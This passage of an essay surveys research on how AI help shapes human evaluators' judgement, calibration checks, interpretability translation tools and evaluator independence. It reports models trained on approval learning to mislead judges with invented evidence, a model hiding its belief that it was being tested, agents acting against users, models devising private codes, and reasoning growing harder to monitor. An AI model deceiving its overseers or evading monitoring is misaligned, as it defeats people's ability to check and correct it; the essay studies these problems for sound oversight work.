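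By September 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

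## How AI help changes human judgement

A human reader caught two saboteurs that Anthropic's automated auditor had failed to expose, and there is wider evidence that people and AI make different mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 416 crowdworkers to 3,957 questions typical of AI oversight, such as whether a chatbot was lying or whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer was taken as the human answer. When people worked without AI, the correlation between their errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini.

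Evaluators who use AI usually see its verdict before forming their own. This can lead them to accept wrong verdicts, make them more confident without making them more accurate, and leave them worse at judging without AI.

### Accepting wrong verdicts

Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet listed up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in those it answered with high confidence. Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Sonnet's list and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's list. On questions that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's help. On questions that the models got right, people's accuracy rose by 7 points with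 Sonnet's help and 12 points with Gemini's.

AI help makes calibration harder to check if it raises acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. Suppose people judged a model's answers with the success rates from the Sonnet comparison. Without help, they would accept about 76% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones. With help, they would accept about 84% and 79%. If the model's accuracy then fell from 95% to 80%, the share of answers they accepted would fall by only 2 points without help and 0.6 points with it. Both drops are small partly because Shi and colleagues chose questions that were hard for people and AI alike.

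The comparison was observational, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the drop. One result does point to the AI's influence. When Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another on its list was right, only 11% of people who picked from the list chose the right answer on a test of lying, and 16% on a test of emotional understanding. They couldn't see the ranking, so the same wrong answer apparently looked best to them too.

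Experts can also defer to AI when the correct verdict is in front of them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with each of its five answers marked correct or incorrect, and a score of 5 out of 10 that was randomly attributed to a colleague or to an AI. When the fair score was 8, the teachers' revised scores were on average 1.4 points from it if the label named a colleague and 1.6 if it named an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the distance from the fair score was 22% larger under the AI label. When the fair score was 2, the label made no detectable difference.

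In a calibration check, the AI label would therefore have mattered only for errors that make a model look overconfident when it isn't. But teachers did worse with lenient scores regardless of the label, ending up 1.8 to 1.9 points from the fair score.

In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou explains the asymmetry by saying people take strictness in an AI for competence. The survey data only partly fit this explanation. Teachers rated the AI less able than the colleague in both cases, though the difference was smaller when the score was harsh. They also gave these ratings after grading, so some may have been justifying what they had just done.

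People's attitudes to AI also seem to affect how well they catch its errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 crowdworkers check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. The workers caught 82% of typing errors but only 31% of errors that they could catch only by understanding the rules for which figures counted. Among those who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, people with a favourable view of it missed more errors. Sceptics were more accurate overall, despite raising more false alarms. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their accuracy.

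Other results from the same experiment suggest that it is hard to make reviewers more careful. People who first saw three wrong figures were no more alert afterwards than people who first saw three right ones. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no difference either. People who had to type in the correct figure after flagging an error flagged fewer figures and missed more errors. Beck and colleagues present this as a warning, although the requirement also reduced false alarms and didn't lower overall accuracy. The increase in missed errors still matters to an evaluator worried about hidden overconfidence.

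Warnings may help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had read such a warning later said they had noticed mistakes in an AI's advice, compared with 82% of people who had not read one. The two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not reliably differ.

### More confident but no more accurate

Checking an AI's answer can strengthen a person's belief in it even when it is wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 British freelancers 48 two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, a participant went through these steps:

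1. State a probability for each option.
2. Read GPT-4's answer, knowing only that its answers were correct most of the time, and revise the probability.
3. Spend about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI.
4. State a final probability.

Half of the participants also received research questions from GPT-4 that were meant to help them test its answer. Their final answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the other participants. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so anyone who accepted all its answers without doing any research would have scored about the same. The research questions may have been weak. Experts thought that only 39% of the research questions for GPT-4's twelve wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

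Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing the research, even when those answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. But many participants treated an answer as confirmed when they just hadn't found anything that contradicted it. One wrote that they had found nothing that contradicted the AI's answer, so it had to be correct.

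Finding nothing is some evidence, but usually not much. Suppose someone is 75% sure of an answer, and their research would expose one wrong answer in five and never cast doubt on a right one. If they find nothing, their confidence should rise to

$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.8} \approx 0.79.$$

Evaluators' average confidence in wrong answers should fall, because the research exposes some of them as wrong. In this case it would fall from 75% to 63%. In the experiment it rose, which suggests that participants gave too much weight to finding no error.

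A reader can also be overconfident in a model that is fairly well calibrated. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares models' confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read the models' answers and explanations. The people were much worse calibrated, and on multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. An evaluator who asks an AI to explain an odd result faces the same risk.

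Training can make this worse by rewarding whatever persuades people. In the standard demonstration, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small models to win approval. People judged the models' answers before and after training, with three minutes for a question about a long passage and ten for a computer program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers hardly became more accurate. In one of the tests on passages, judges accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards, and they were often confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

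The trained models learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, though nobody had asked them to mislead. The programs they wrote became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. If a model is right 80% of the time and judges accept all its right answers, the increase in wrong answers accepted would raise its measured accuracy from 88% to 93%.

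*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar effect. Training for approval raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that are true but misleading. *RLHS* (2025) tests a remedy in which people rate an answer only after seeing a simulation of what happens if they follow it. Models trained on these ratings did better than models trained on immediate approval. The method requires someone to simulate the consequences, which is easier for a shopping recommendation than for a safety evaluation.

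### Why deference hides a loss of calibration

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people using a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either people or the chatbot alone. The result encouraged researchers who hope that people can oversee models more knowledgeable than themselves. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 attempts at factual exam questions from that study. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered what they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the rest. The pattern doesn't prove this, since harder questions would also take more messages.

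That strategy can beat both the person and the model without anyone catching an error. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions, and the model is right on 70% of questions whether or not the person knows them. Alone, the person gets 55% right by guessing at the rest. If they accept the model's answers instead, they get

$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 82\%.$$

If an update lowers the model's accuracy to 50% on the questions the person can't answer, the combined score falls to 70%. The person has no way to notice, because they accept these answers without checking. If the model instead improves until it can correctly answer every question the person can, the person adds nothing to the combined score.

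People who are more careful check the answers with low stated confidence, which saves a lot of work while the model is calibrated. Suppose a model gives 600 answers at 95% confidence, 30 of them wrong, and 400 at 60%, 160 of them wrong. An evaluator checks only those 400. An update then changes none of the answers but raises the stated confidence of 200 of them from 60% to 95%, and 80 of those 200 are wrong.

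| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at 60%, all checked | 400 | 200 |
| Errors the evaluator finds | 160 | 80 |
| Answers at 95%, none checked | 600 | 800 |
| Errors the evaluator misses | 30 | 110 |
| Accuracy at 95% | 95% | 86% |

The evaluator has half as much to check and finds half as many errors, so the model appears to have improved, but the number of missed errors has nearly quadrupled. If the update had instead made some of the original 600 answers wrong, the evaluator would have seen no change. An evaluator who has people check only the verdicts a grader is unsure of would likewise miss errors in the grader's confident verdicts.

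### When people and AI do better together

Some combinations of people and AI are more accurate than either alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had crowdworkers and an AI judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the crowdworkers' majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the human verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%.

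The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. The best was to show them search results and quotations the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict. This raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with this help and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be chance. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did even better where the verdict was right but significantly worse where it was wrong. Showing only the evidence and taking a majority vote among several people brought the combined accuracy to 91.3%.

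Jain and colleagues point out that the result depends on the AI's confidence being fairly well calibrated. Even so, their figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, and that about 125 of them were in sentences where the combined system used the AI's verdict without a human check. Had the AI been more overconfident, more of its errors would have gone unchecked. The design can benefit from calibrated confidence, but it can't show whether the confidence is still calibrated.

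The gains have also been hard to reproduce on other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested similar methods on knowledge questions, long texts and conversations that might involve deception. Combining people with AI raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference the study was too small to confirm. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

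Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be chance. The help didn't make people worse at catching the AI's errors, whereas it did in the experiments by Shi and colleagues. This may be because an AI makes a less persuasive case for an answer when its confidence is low.

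People still have a lot to contribute. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, unaided people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions. A system that always chose the right answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But nobody knows how to choose that well. The researchers tried 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and human groups. Even after they picked the best selection rule for each using the test results, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than that of people or the AI alone, whichever did better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 review of 106 earlier experiments, cited by Recchia and colleagues, similarly found that combinations did worse on average than the better of person and AI, but tended to gain where people were more accurate than the AI.

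Another approach is to have people answer before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that measures like this reduce over-reliance, and Shi and colleagues recommend testing them on confidently wrong answers. Recchia's participants stated a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, yet they still came to trust its mistakes. A first guess probably offers little protection to someone who knows nothing about the subject, but it should be more useful to an evaluator who can work out an answer. If that evaluator records their first answer and doesn't revise it, it remains an independent label even if they later change their mind.

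Another option is to show people both sides of a question. In an extended version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which some of the 192 participants read AI arguments for each of the two answers before talking to the model. These participants were more accurate when the model was wrong, but not clearly more accurate overall. In the Google DeepMind study, a similar debate between two versions of the AI neither helped nor misled people.

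### When the help is withdrawn

An evaluator who can no longer judge without AI can't supply independent labels. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) looked for the start of such a loss in three randomised trials with 1,222 participants. Some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 available, and others did the same problems without it. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone.

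| Task | Solved after AI help | Solved with no earlier help | Skipped after AI help | Skipped with no earlier help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial's result exaggerates the effect because Liu and colleagues left out people who solved fewer than three of the early problems, and people with AI could have GPT-5 solve those for them. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 41 of the 163 people who worked alone but only 6 of the 191 who had AI. The second trial corrected for this by testing everyone beforehand. The difference in problems solved shrank from 16 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

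How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second trial, 61% of those with access said they had mainly asked it for answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people who had never had help. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Adults don't lose the ability to handle fractions in ten or fifteen minutes. The people without AI spent that time practising, and nobody's pay depended on getting answers right, so lost practice and less willingness to make an effort could explain most of the difference. Willingness still matters for evaluators, because checking an answer by hand is tedious and an AI verdict is always available. For professionals, Liu and colleagues cite an observational study of whether doctors lose skill after using AI during colonoscopies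 (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), but they note that most earlier evidence of this kind is correlational.

Practice can also make people better judges. Between the first and last rounds of the Google DeepMind study, the accuracy of people working without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. By the last round, seeing the AI's evidence no longer improved people's verdicts on the difficult sentences, and seeing its reasoning, verdict and confidence made those verdicts worse. Help that is useful to beginners can become harmful as they gain experience, so an evaluation team would have to keep testing whether its AI tools still improve its judgement.

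### From crowdworkers to professional evaluators

Most of these participants were probably more deferential than professional evaluators would be. They answered questions outside their own fields, for modest pay and often under time pressure. Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias they found may not appear among experts or on easier questions. Professional evaluators can run code, consult specialists and spend days on a single result. They also know they are looking for faults, whereas many crowdworkers just want to finish the task.

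Other differences may matter less than they seem. The teachers were expert graders and had the answers marked for them, yet harsh AI scores still influenced them. Signs of deference were clearest among younger, more highly educated and more technologically confident teachers, although the differences between groups were uncertain. AI evaluators tend to fit that description. They also sometimes have to judge answers in fields they don't know. And they are short of time, as the METR investigators found when they had to rely on agents' accounts of episodes they couldn't check.

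The sizes of these effects may therefore be different for professional evaluators. But professionals who check only the answers a model is unconfident about will still miss errors in its confident answers, however skilled they are, because they don't check the confident ones.

With fairly little effort, a team could measure how much its evaluators defer to AI. It would plant confident answers it knows are wrong among those under review, and the evaluators would judge a random half with AI help and the rest without. If help reduced the share of planted errors they caught from 37% to 21%, as Sonnet's list did with the crowdworkers, the team would need about 120 planted errors in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

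## What independent human understanding of a model would require

A team may know how much its evaluators defer to AI and still not understand the model they are judging. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) includes a case that shows what understanding adds. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, was given an animation script to explain, containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so with the numbers 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. One explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, and the stated range was wrong in 26 of 30 attempts.

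An evaluator can accept that Gemma is wrong because an AI grader marked the answer wrong, or verify the error by working through the arithmetic or running the script. To understand the error, the evaluator must know why Gemma makes it. When Karvonen and colleagues renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", triggered the error, while neutral names such as "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. Someone who knows this can predict which other scripts Gemma will misread, without asking an AI.

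An AI agent found the cause in this case, but the explanation still qualifies because anyone can test it by renaming the parameters and counting the errors. People can learn about a model from an AI, as long as they can later use what they learned without the AI.

### A test of comprehension

Researchers already measure something similar called simulatability, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as how well someone can predict a model's outputs after seeing its explanations. Early studies tested people, which was hard to do at scale, and many later ones used AI instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model with the same architecture to predict the first model's outputs, and treats the second model's success as an estimate of how useful the explanations would be to people. *Not All Explanations Simulate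 Equally* (2026) also uses a language model as the predictor, and finds that fluent explanations don't necessarily lead to better predictions.

An AI predictor may do well because it resembles the model, regardless of what the explanation contains. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns in its subtitle that such simulators can bypass explanations. An evaluator therefore has to test people to find out whether they understand a model.

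In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested how well people could predict the answers of GPT-4, by now an old model. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, a "robot's" answer and a follow-up question. They predicted the robot's next answer, even if they thought it would be wrong, and gave their confidence and reasons. They predicted better when they could also read the robot's explanation of its first answer. AI judges improved too, the weaker one by about 31 percentage points and the stronger one by about 15. The stronger judge gained less because it already predicted fairly well without the explanation.

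A similar test could measure whether people know where a model will be confidently wrong:

1. The team studies the model with any tools it likes, then writes down where it expects confident errors and why.
2. Someone outside the team collects new questions, mostly from real use, and keeps those that the model answers with 95% confidence.
3. Team members see each question but not the model's answer. Working without AI, they state the probability that the model got it wrong.
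4. Independent labels settle which answers were wrong, and the Brier score measures how good the predictions were.

The team should predict the model's errors without seeing its answers, because a specialist who saw them could find errors by checking, which would be verification. Even without the answers, a specialist may expect errors because a question is hard. Another specialist who has never studied the model should therefore predict errors on the same questions, and only how much more accurate the team is than that person counts as understanding of the model.

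The updated model in the earlier example gives 600 answers at 95% confidence and gets 90 wrong. Sixty of those errors might fall among 100 questions of one kind.

| What the evaluator has done | Predicted chance of error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the model's stated confidence | 5% for every answer | 0.1375 |
| Verified its overall accuracy | 15% for every answer | 0.1275 |
| Comprehended where it goes wrong | 60% for 100 answers, 6% for the other 500 | 0.0870 |

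Verifying the overall accuracy improves the score only slightly, because the evaluator still doesn't know which answers to distrust. To demonstrate comprehension by showing that the predictions in the last row beat those in the row above, an evaluator needs about 190 labels for an 80% chance of success, compared with 53 to detect the overconfidence.

Good predictions might also rest on a pattern that nobody can explain, so the test should include altered questions, where the team predicts how the model will behave without the supposed cause. CHIVE, a system that Karvonen and colleagues built, could supply many of these. Its AI agent edits a prompt, runs the model repeatedly and measures how often the behaviour occurs. An edit counts as making a difference if the rate changes by at least 50 percentage points, and as making none if it changes by 15 or less. A full investigation costs one or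 two dollars. Each result comes from running the model, so it doesn't depend on the agent's opinion of the cause. But an AI still chooses which behaviours to investigate, so people would have to add cases of their own.

### What the evidence would cost

To form their own expectations of a model, people have to read its answers and transcripts, since a summary leaves out whatever its writer thought unimportant. At two minutes a page, a 30-page transcript takes an hour, and 100 of them would take one person two and a half weeks of full-time reading. People should pick at least some of the transcripts at random, because if an AI selects them all, it also shapes what people expect.

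People also need to judge a random sample of the model's answers without using AI. Their judgments provide an accuracy figure and the labels for the prediction test. The team can also plant the errors found in this sample to measure how many its whole process misses.

Suppose someone slips 50 known errors into the answers under review, and they pass through three stages.

| Stage | Errors that reach it | Errors it catches | Share caught |
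|---|---|---|---|
| AI grader marks the answer as wrong | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Analysis agent mentions it in its report | 35 | 25 | 71% |
| Human reader confirms it | 25 | 20 | 80% |

Each stage does reasonably well, yet the process as a whole catches only 40% of the planted errors. If it also finds 36 real errors among the model's 600 confident answers, the estimated total is

$$\frac{36}{0.4} = 90.$$

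The estimate is rough because it rests on only 50 planted errors, and the true total could be from about 67 to 136. A calibrated model would have made about 30 errors. The team can therefore tell that the model is overconfident, even though their process missed more than half of the errors.

The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones. If the process catches real errors only half as often as planted ones, the 36 real errors it found imply a total of 180. Invented errors are probably too easy to catch, so it is better to reuse the model's own errors from the random sample, which include the kinds that AI tools overlook. The sample will still lack any errors that the human judges missed. When 15% of a model's confident answers are wrong, finding 50 errors requires labeling about 333 of those answers. Whoever plants the errors has to keep the list away from colleagues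 and from any AI tool that can search the team's files.

The people who supply these labels need regular practice judging without AI, because their skill may fade when AI does the work. Judging the random sample can provide that practice without taking extra time.

People should also be able to follow how a test works. For each part of it, someone on the team should be able to explain what a miscalibrated model would do differently from a calibrated one. If an AI wrote the test, people need to read a random selection of the questions and all the scoring code, which limits how large and complicated that code can be. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, a Forethought essay about AI tools that help people find out what is true, recommends tools with records that people can inspect when they disagree about whether to trust a tool, though this helps only if someone has time to read the records.

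Labels are likely to be the largest expense. At half an hour each, 333 labels would take one specialist 167 hours, or about a month. Labeling that many in each of 20 domains would take about 3,340 hours, so eight or nine specialists would have to work full time to finish in ten weeks, the interval between two recent Claude releases. At $120 an hour, the labels would cost about $400,000, roughly the value of the computing credits that the Hugging Face investigators used.

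A large AI company could afford that, but it may become less willing to. Forethought points out that human judgement becomes disproportionately expensive as AI automates more of the research around it. Once an AI can build a test in an afternoon, a month of expert labeling looks excessive, even if it looked modest when building the test also took a month.

### Whether looking inside a model is enough

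Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a network, which might let people understand a model without collecting so many answers. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to break a network into understandable parts and explain completely how those parts produce its behaviour. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has shifted towards work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text is proving more practical. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such translations, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

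Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, even people who read everything a model writes could see less of what led to its answers.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes its move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems directly.

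Some researchers are more hopeful about complete explanations. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, offers a working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. It holds that people can now understand most neurons, the basic units of a network, even in models with trillions of parameters. Earlier researchers had found neurons that seemed to do unrelated jobs, such as one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata attributes such neurons mostly to fixable design problems and weak tools. In one image model, almost none of the last layer's neurons had been easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the design, at least 99% were.

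Having a description of every neuron wouldn't be enough for a person to understand the model. For a network with a million neurons, reading one description a minute would take about 16,700 hours, or eight working years. The reader would then have to work out how the neurons combine to produce a confident wrong answer. AI also does much of the describing. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, then tested whether the descriptions predicted when the neurons would fire. Such tests can show that a description is accurate, but a person still has to work out what to expect from the model's answers.

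### How to check a translation

The best-known method for translating internal activity into text is the natural language autoencoder, or NLA, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced. An activation is a list of numbers that records a network's internal state at one point. One language model, the verbalizer, describes the activation in words. A second, the reconstructor, sees only those words and tries to recover the numbers. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $\hat{h}(z)$ the reconstruction, the reward is

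$$r = -\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2,$$

so a description earns more the closer the reconstruction comes to the original.

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't write this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported these findings with other methods, but they acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward truthful descriptions.

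Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a false description can still earn a high reward, because it only has to identify the activation. Similarly, hotel staff can find "the king's room" even if no king ever slept there.

Tests against known facts support this. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took an NLA for a small open model and replaced 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions, one at a time, with false alternatives. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. The true share is probably higher because the test isn't very sensitive, but a good reconstruction evidently depends much more on the gist of a description than on its details.

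Dingeto also trained NLAs on artificial stories whose content was known exactly. In all five runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the verbalizer used false wording that the reconstructor had learned to interpret. When a separately trained reconstructor replaced the original, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. Two models trained together can thus come to rely on false statements, much as a grader can share errors with the model it grades. An independently trained reconstructor can expose those statements.

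*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, comparing their descriptions with the text the model had been reading. From the descriptions alone, an AI reader could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. Yet between 76% and 93% of the claims in those descriptions had no support in the text or contradicted it. In one example, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the passage was about somebody's real name, but gave three wrong names.

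These percentages don't measure how often claims about the model's internal state are false, since a claim missing from the text may describe something the model inferred. The judges were also language models. But Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three models and found that unsupported claims and writing faults increased as the reconstructions improved, so more training of the same kind is unlikely to solve the problem. They devised a different reward that limited the increase in unsupported claims and kept most of the usefulness.

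A verbalizer's descriptions may also reflect what the verbalizer itself has learned, a possibility that *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) investigates. This matters for calibration because an NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes. If the model has wrongly learned that two drugs are safe together, the verbalizer probably has too, and its description may present the error as fact.

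The most relevant evidence for evaluators is whether translations improve predictions. Karvonen and colleagues had an AI agent predict whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The agent could read the transcript and, in some runs, use one of three tools that read activations, including an NLA. None of the tools improved its predictions, although tools of the same kinds had helped agents find quirks that researchers had trained into models. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but presented one as the cause of the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The predictors were all AI agents, and people might gain more from the tools, as the weaker judge did from explanations in Hong and Roth's study. Because tools of these kinds helped with trained quirks but not with these predictions, success at finding planted errors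 may not carry over to natural ones.

Evaluators could still use a translation tool without determining whether its sentences are true. Suppose the tool reports hidden doubt behind 60 of 200 answers that a model gave at 95% confidence. People then label all 200 and find errors in 24 of those 60 and six of the other 140. The reports are useful however the tool produces them, because they separate answers with a 40% error rate from answers with an error rate of about 4%. The evaluators have verified the tool for that kind of question, but they would need new labels before relying on it for another kind, and they still wouldn't know why the model was wrong.

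### Accepting a proof without understanding it

Mathematicians face a similar gap between verifying and understanding. With proof-checking software such as Lean, they can accept a theorem without following its proof.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, object to treating solved problems as the goal. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. After people solve a famous problem, mathematicians normally spend years discussing and simplifying the solution, until a student can learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that a fast supply of true-or-false results will cut this process short. They add that years of training also teach people to ask new questions, which evaluators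 need to do as well.

Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, recalls that the Fields medalist William Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding instead of how they prove theorems.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects the medallists' objections to become less convincing over time. In a reply in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding changes. For example, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages written by many people, and no single mathematician can fully absorb it. Nguyen thinks groups of mathematicians could interpret AI's work in the same way.

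Nguyen's example suggests that no single person has to understand a whole model. One evaluator might know how it fails on drug questions and another how it fails on code, and they could take the prediction test as a team. But somebody has to understand each part. If the members know each other's parts only through an AI's summary, and none of them can predict the model's errors in a domain without that AI, the team doesn't understand that domain.

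Mathematicians who don't understand a checked proof still know that the theorem is true. Evaluators rarely have such strong evidence about a model. To prove that a model is right 95% of the time when it gives answers about drug interactions with 95% confidence, someone would have to formally define a right answer, even for questions that users haven't asked yet. Whether an answer is right also depends on what the drugs do in the body. Software can prove narrower claims, such as that a program the model wrote always returns a sorted list. Unlike a theorem, a finding about a model's calibration may stop being true after an update.

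### Access, time and money

Evaluators can't understand a model if its developer doesn't let them study it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR said after the attack on Hugging Face that outside investigators of such incidents should be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and search the training data with AI classifiers. For deeper investigations, METR would like experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The team that later went to OpenAI had six days there and couldn't run the research model behind most of the agents.

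Evaluators who check calibration need some of the same access. They have to put their own questions to a version of the model that stays fixed while they collect labels. They also need a random sample of real conversations, which only the company can supply.

Redaction can undermine such a sample, even when the company has good reasons for it, such as protecting users' privacy. Suppose evaluators draw 1,000 transcripts at random, the company withholds 50, and the evaluators find serious problems in 20 of the other 950. The full sample could contain anywhere from 20 to 70 transcripts with serious problems, and most of them could be among the 50 withheld. A company could reduce this uncertainty by disclosing how many transcripts it withheld and why, and by letting a few trusted outsiders read them under a confidentiality agreement.

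*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, even as the field faces questions about its science and independence. CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR, has published an open letter on the conditions under which evaluators should work inside AI companies. One condition is that the evaluators be "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the forum's own members don't meet it. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities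 and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that monitored oil companies. He also applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

His criticism concerns how the field is organised and how the public sees it. It doesn't show that any particular assessment was wrong, and METR has published findings that embarrassed the companies, including 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Financial ties could still influence which questions evaluators ask, and their published reports wouldn't reveal the questions they never considered. Bak-Coleman's critique also relied partly on AI, which he discloses using extensively to make his chart of these ties.

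An evaluation needs evaluators who are financially independent of the company that made the model, and labels that don't share the model's mistakes. A rule about funding ensures only the first. An evaluator with no ties to the company may still grade its model with another model that makes the same mistakes. A company employee who looks up each answer in a medical reference produces labels free of those mistakes, but the employer may influence which answers get checked or published.

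### Whether sampling would be enough

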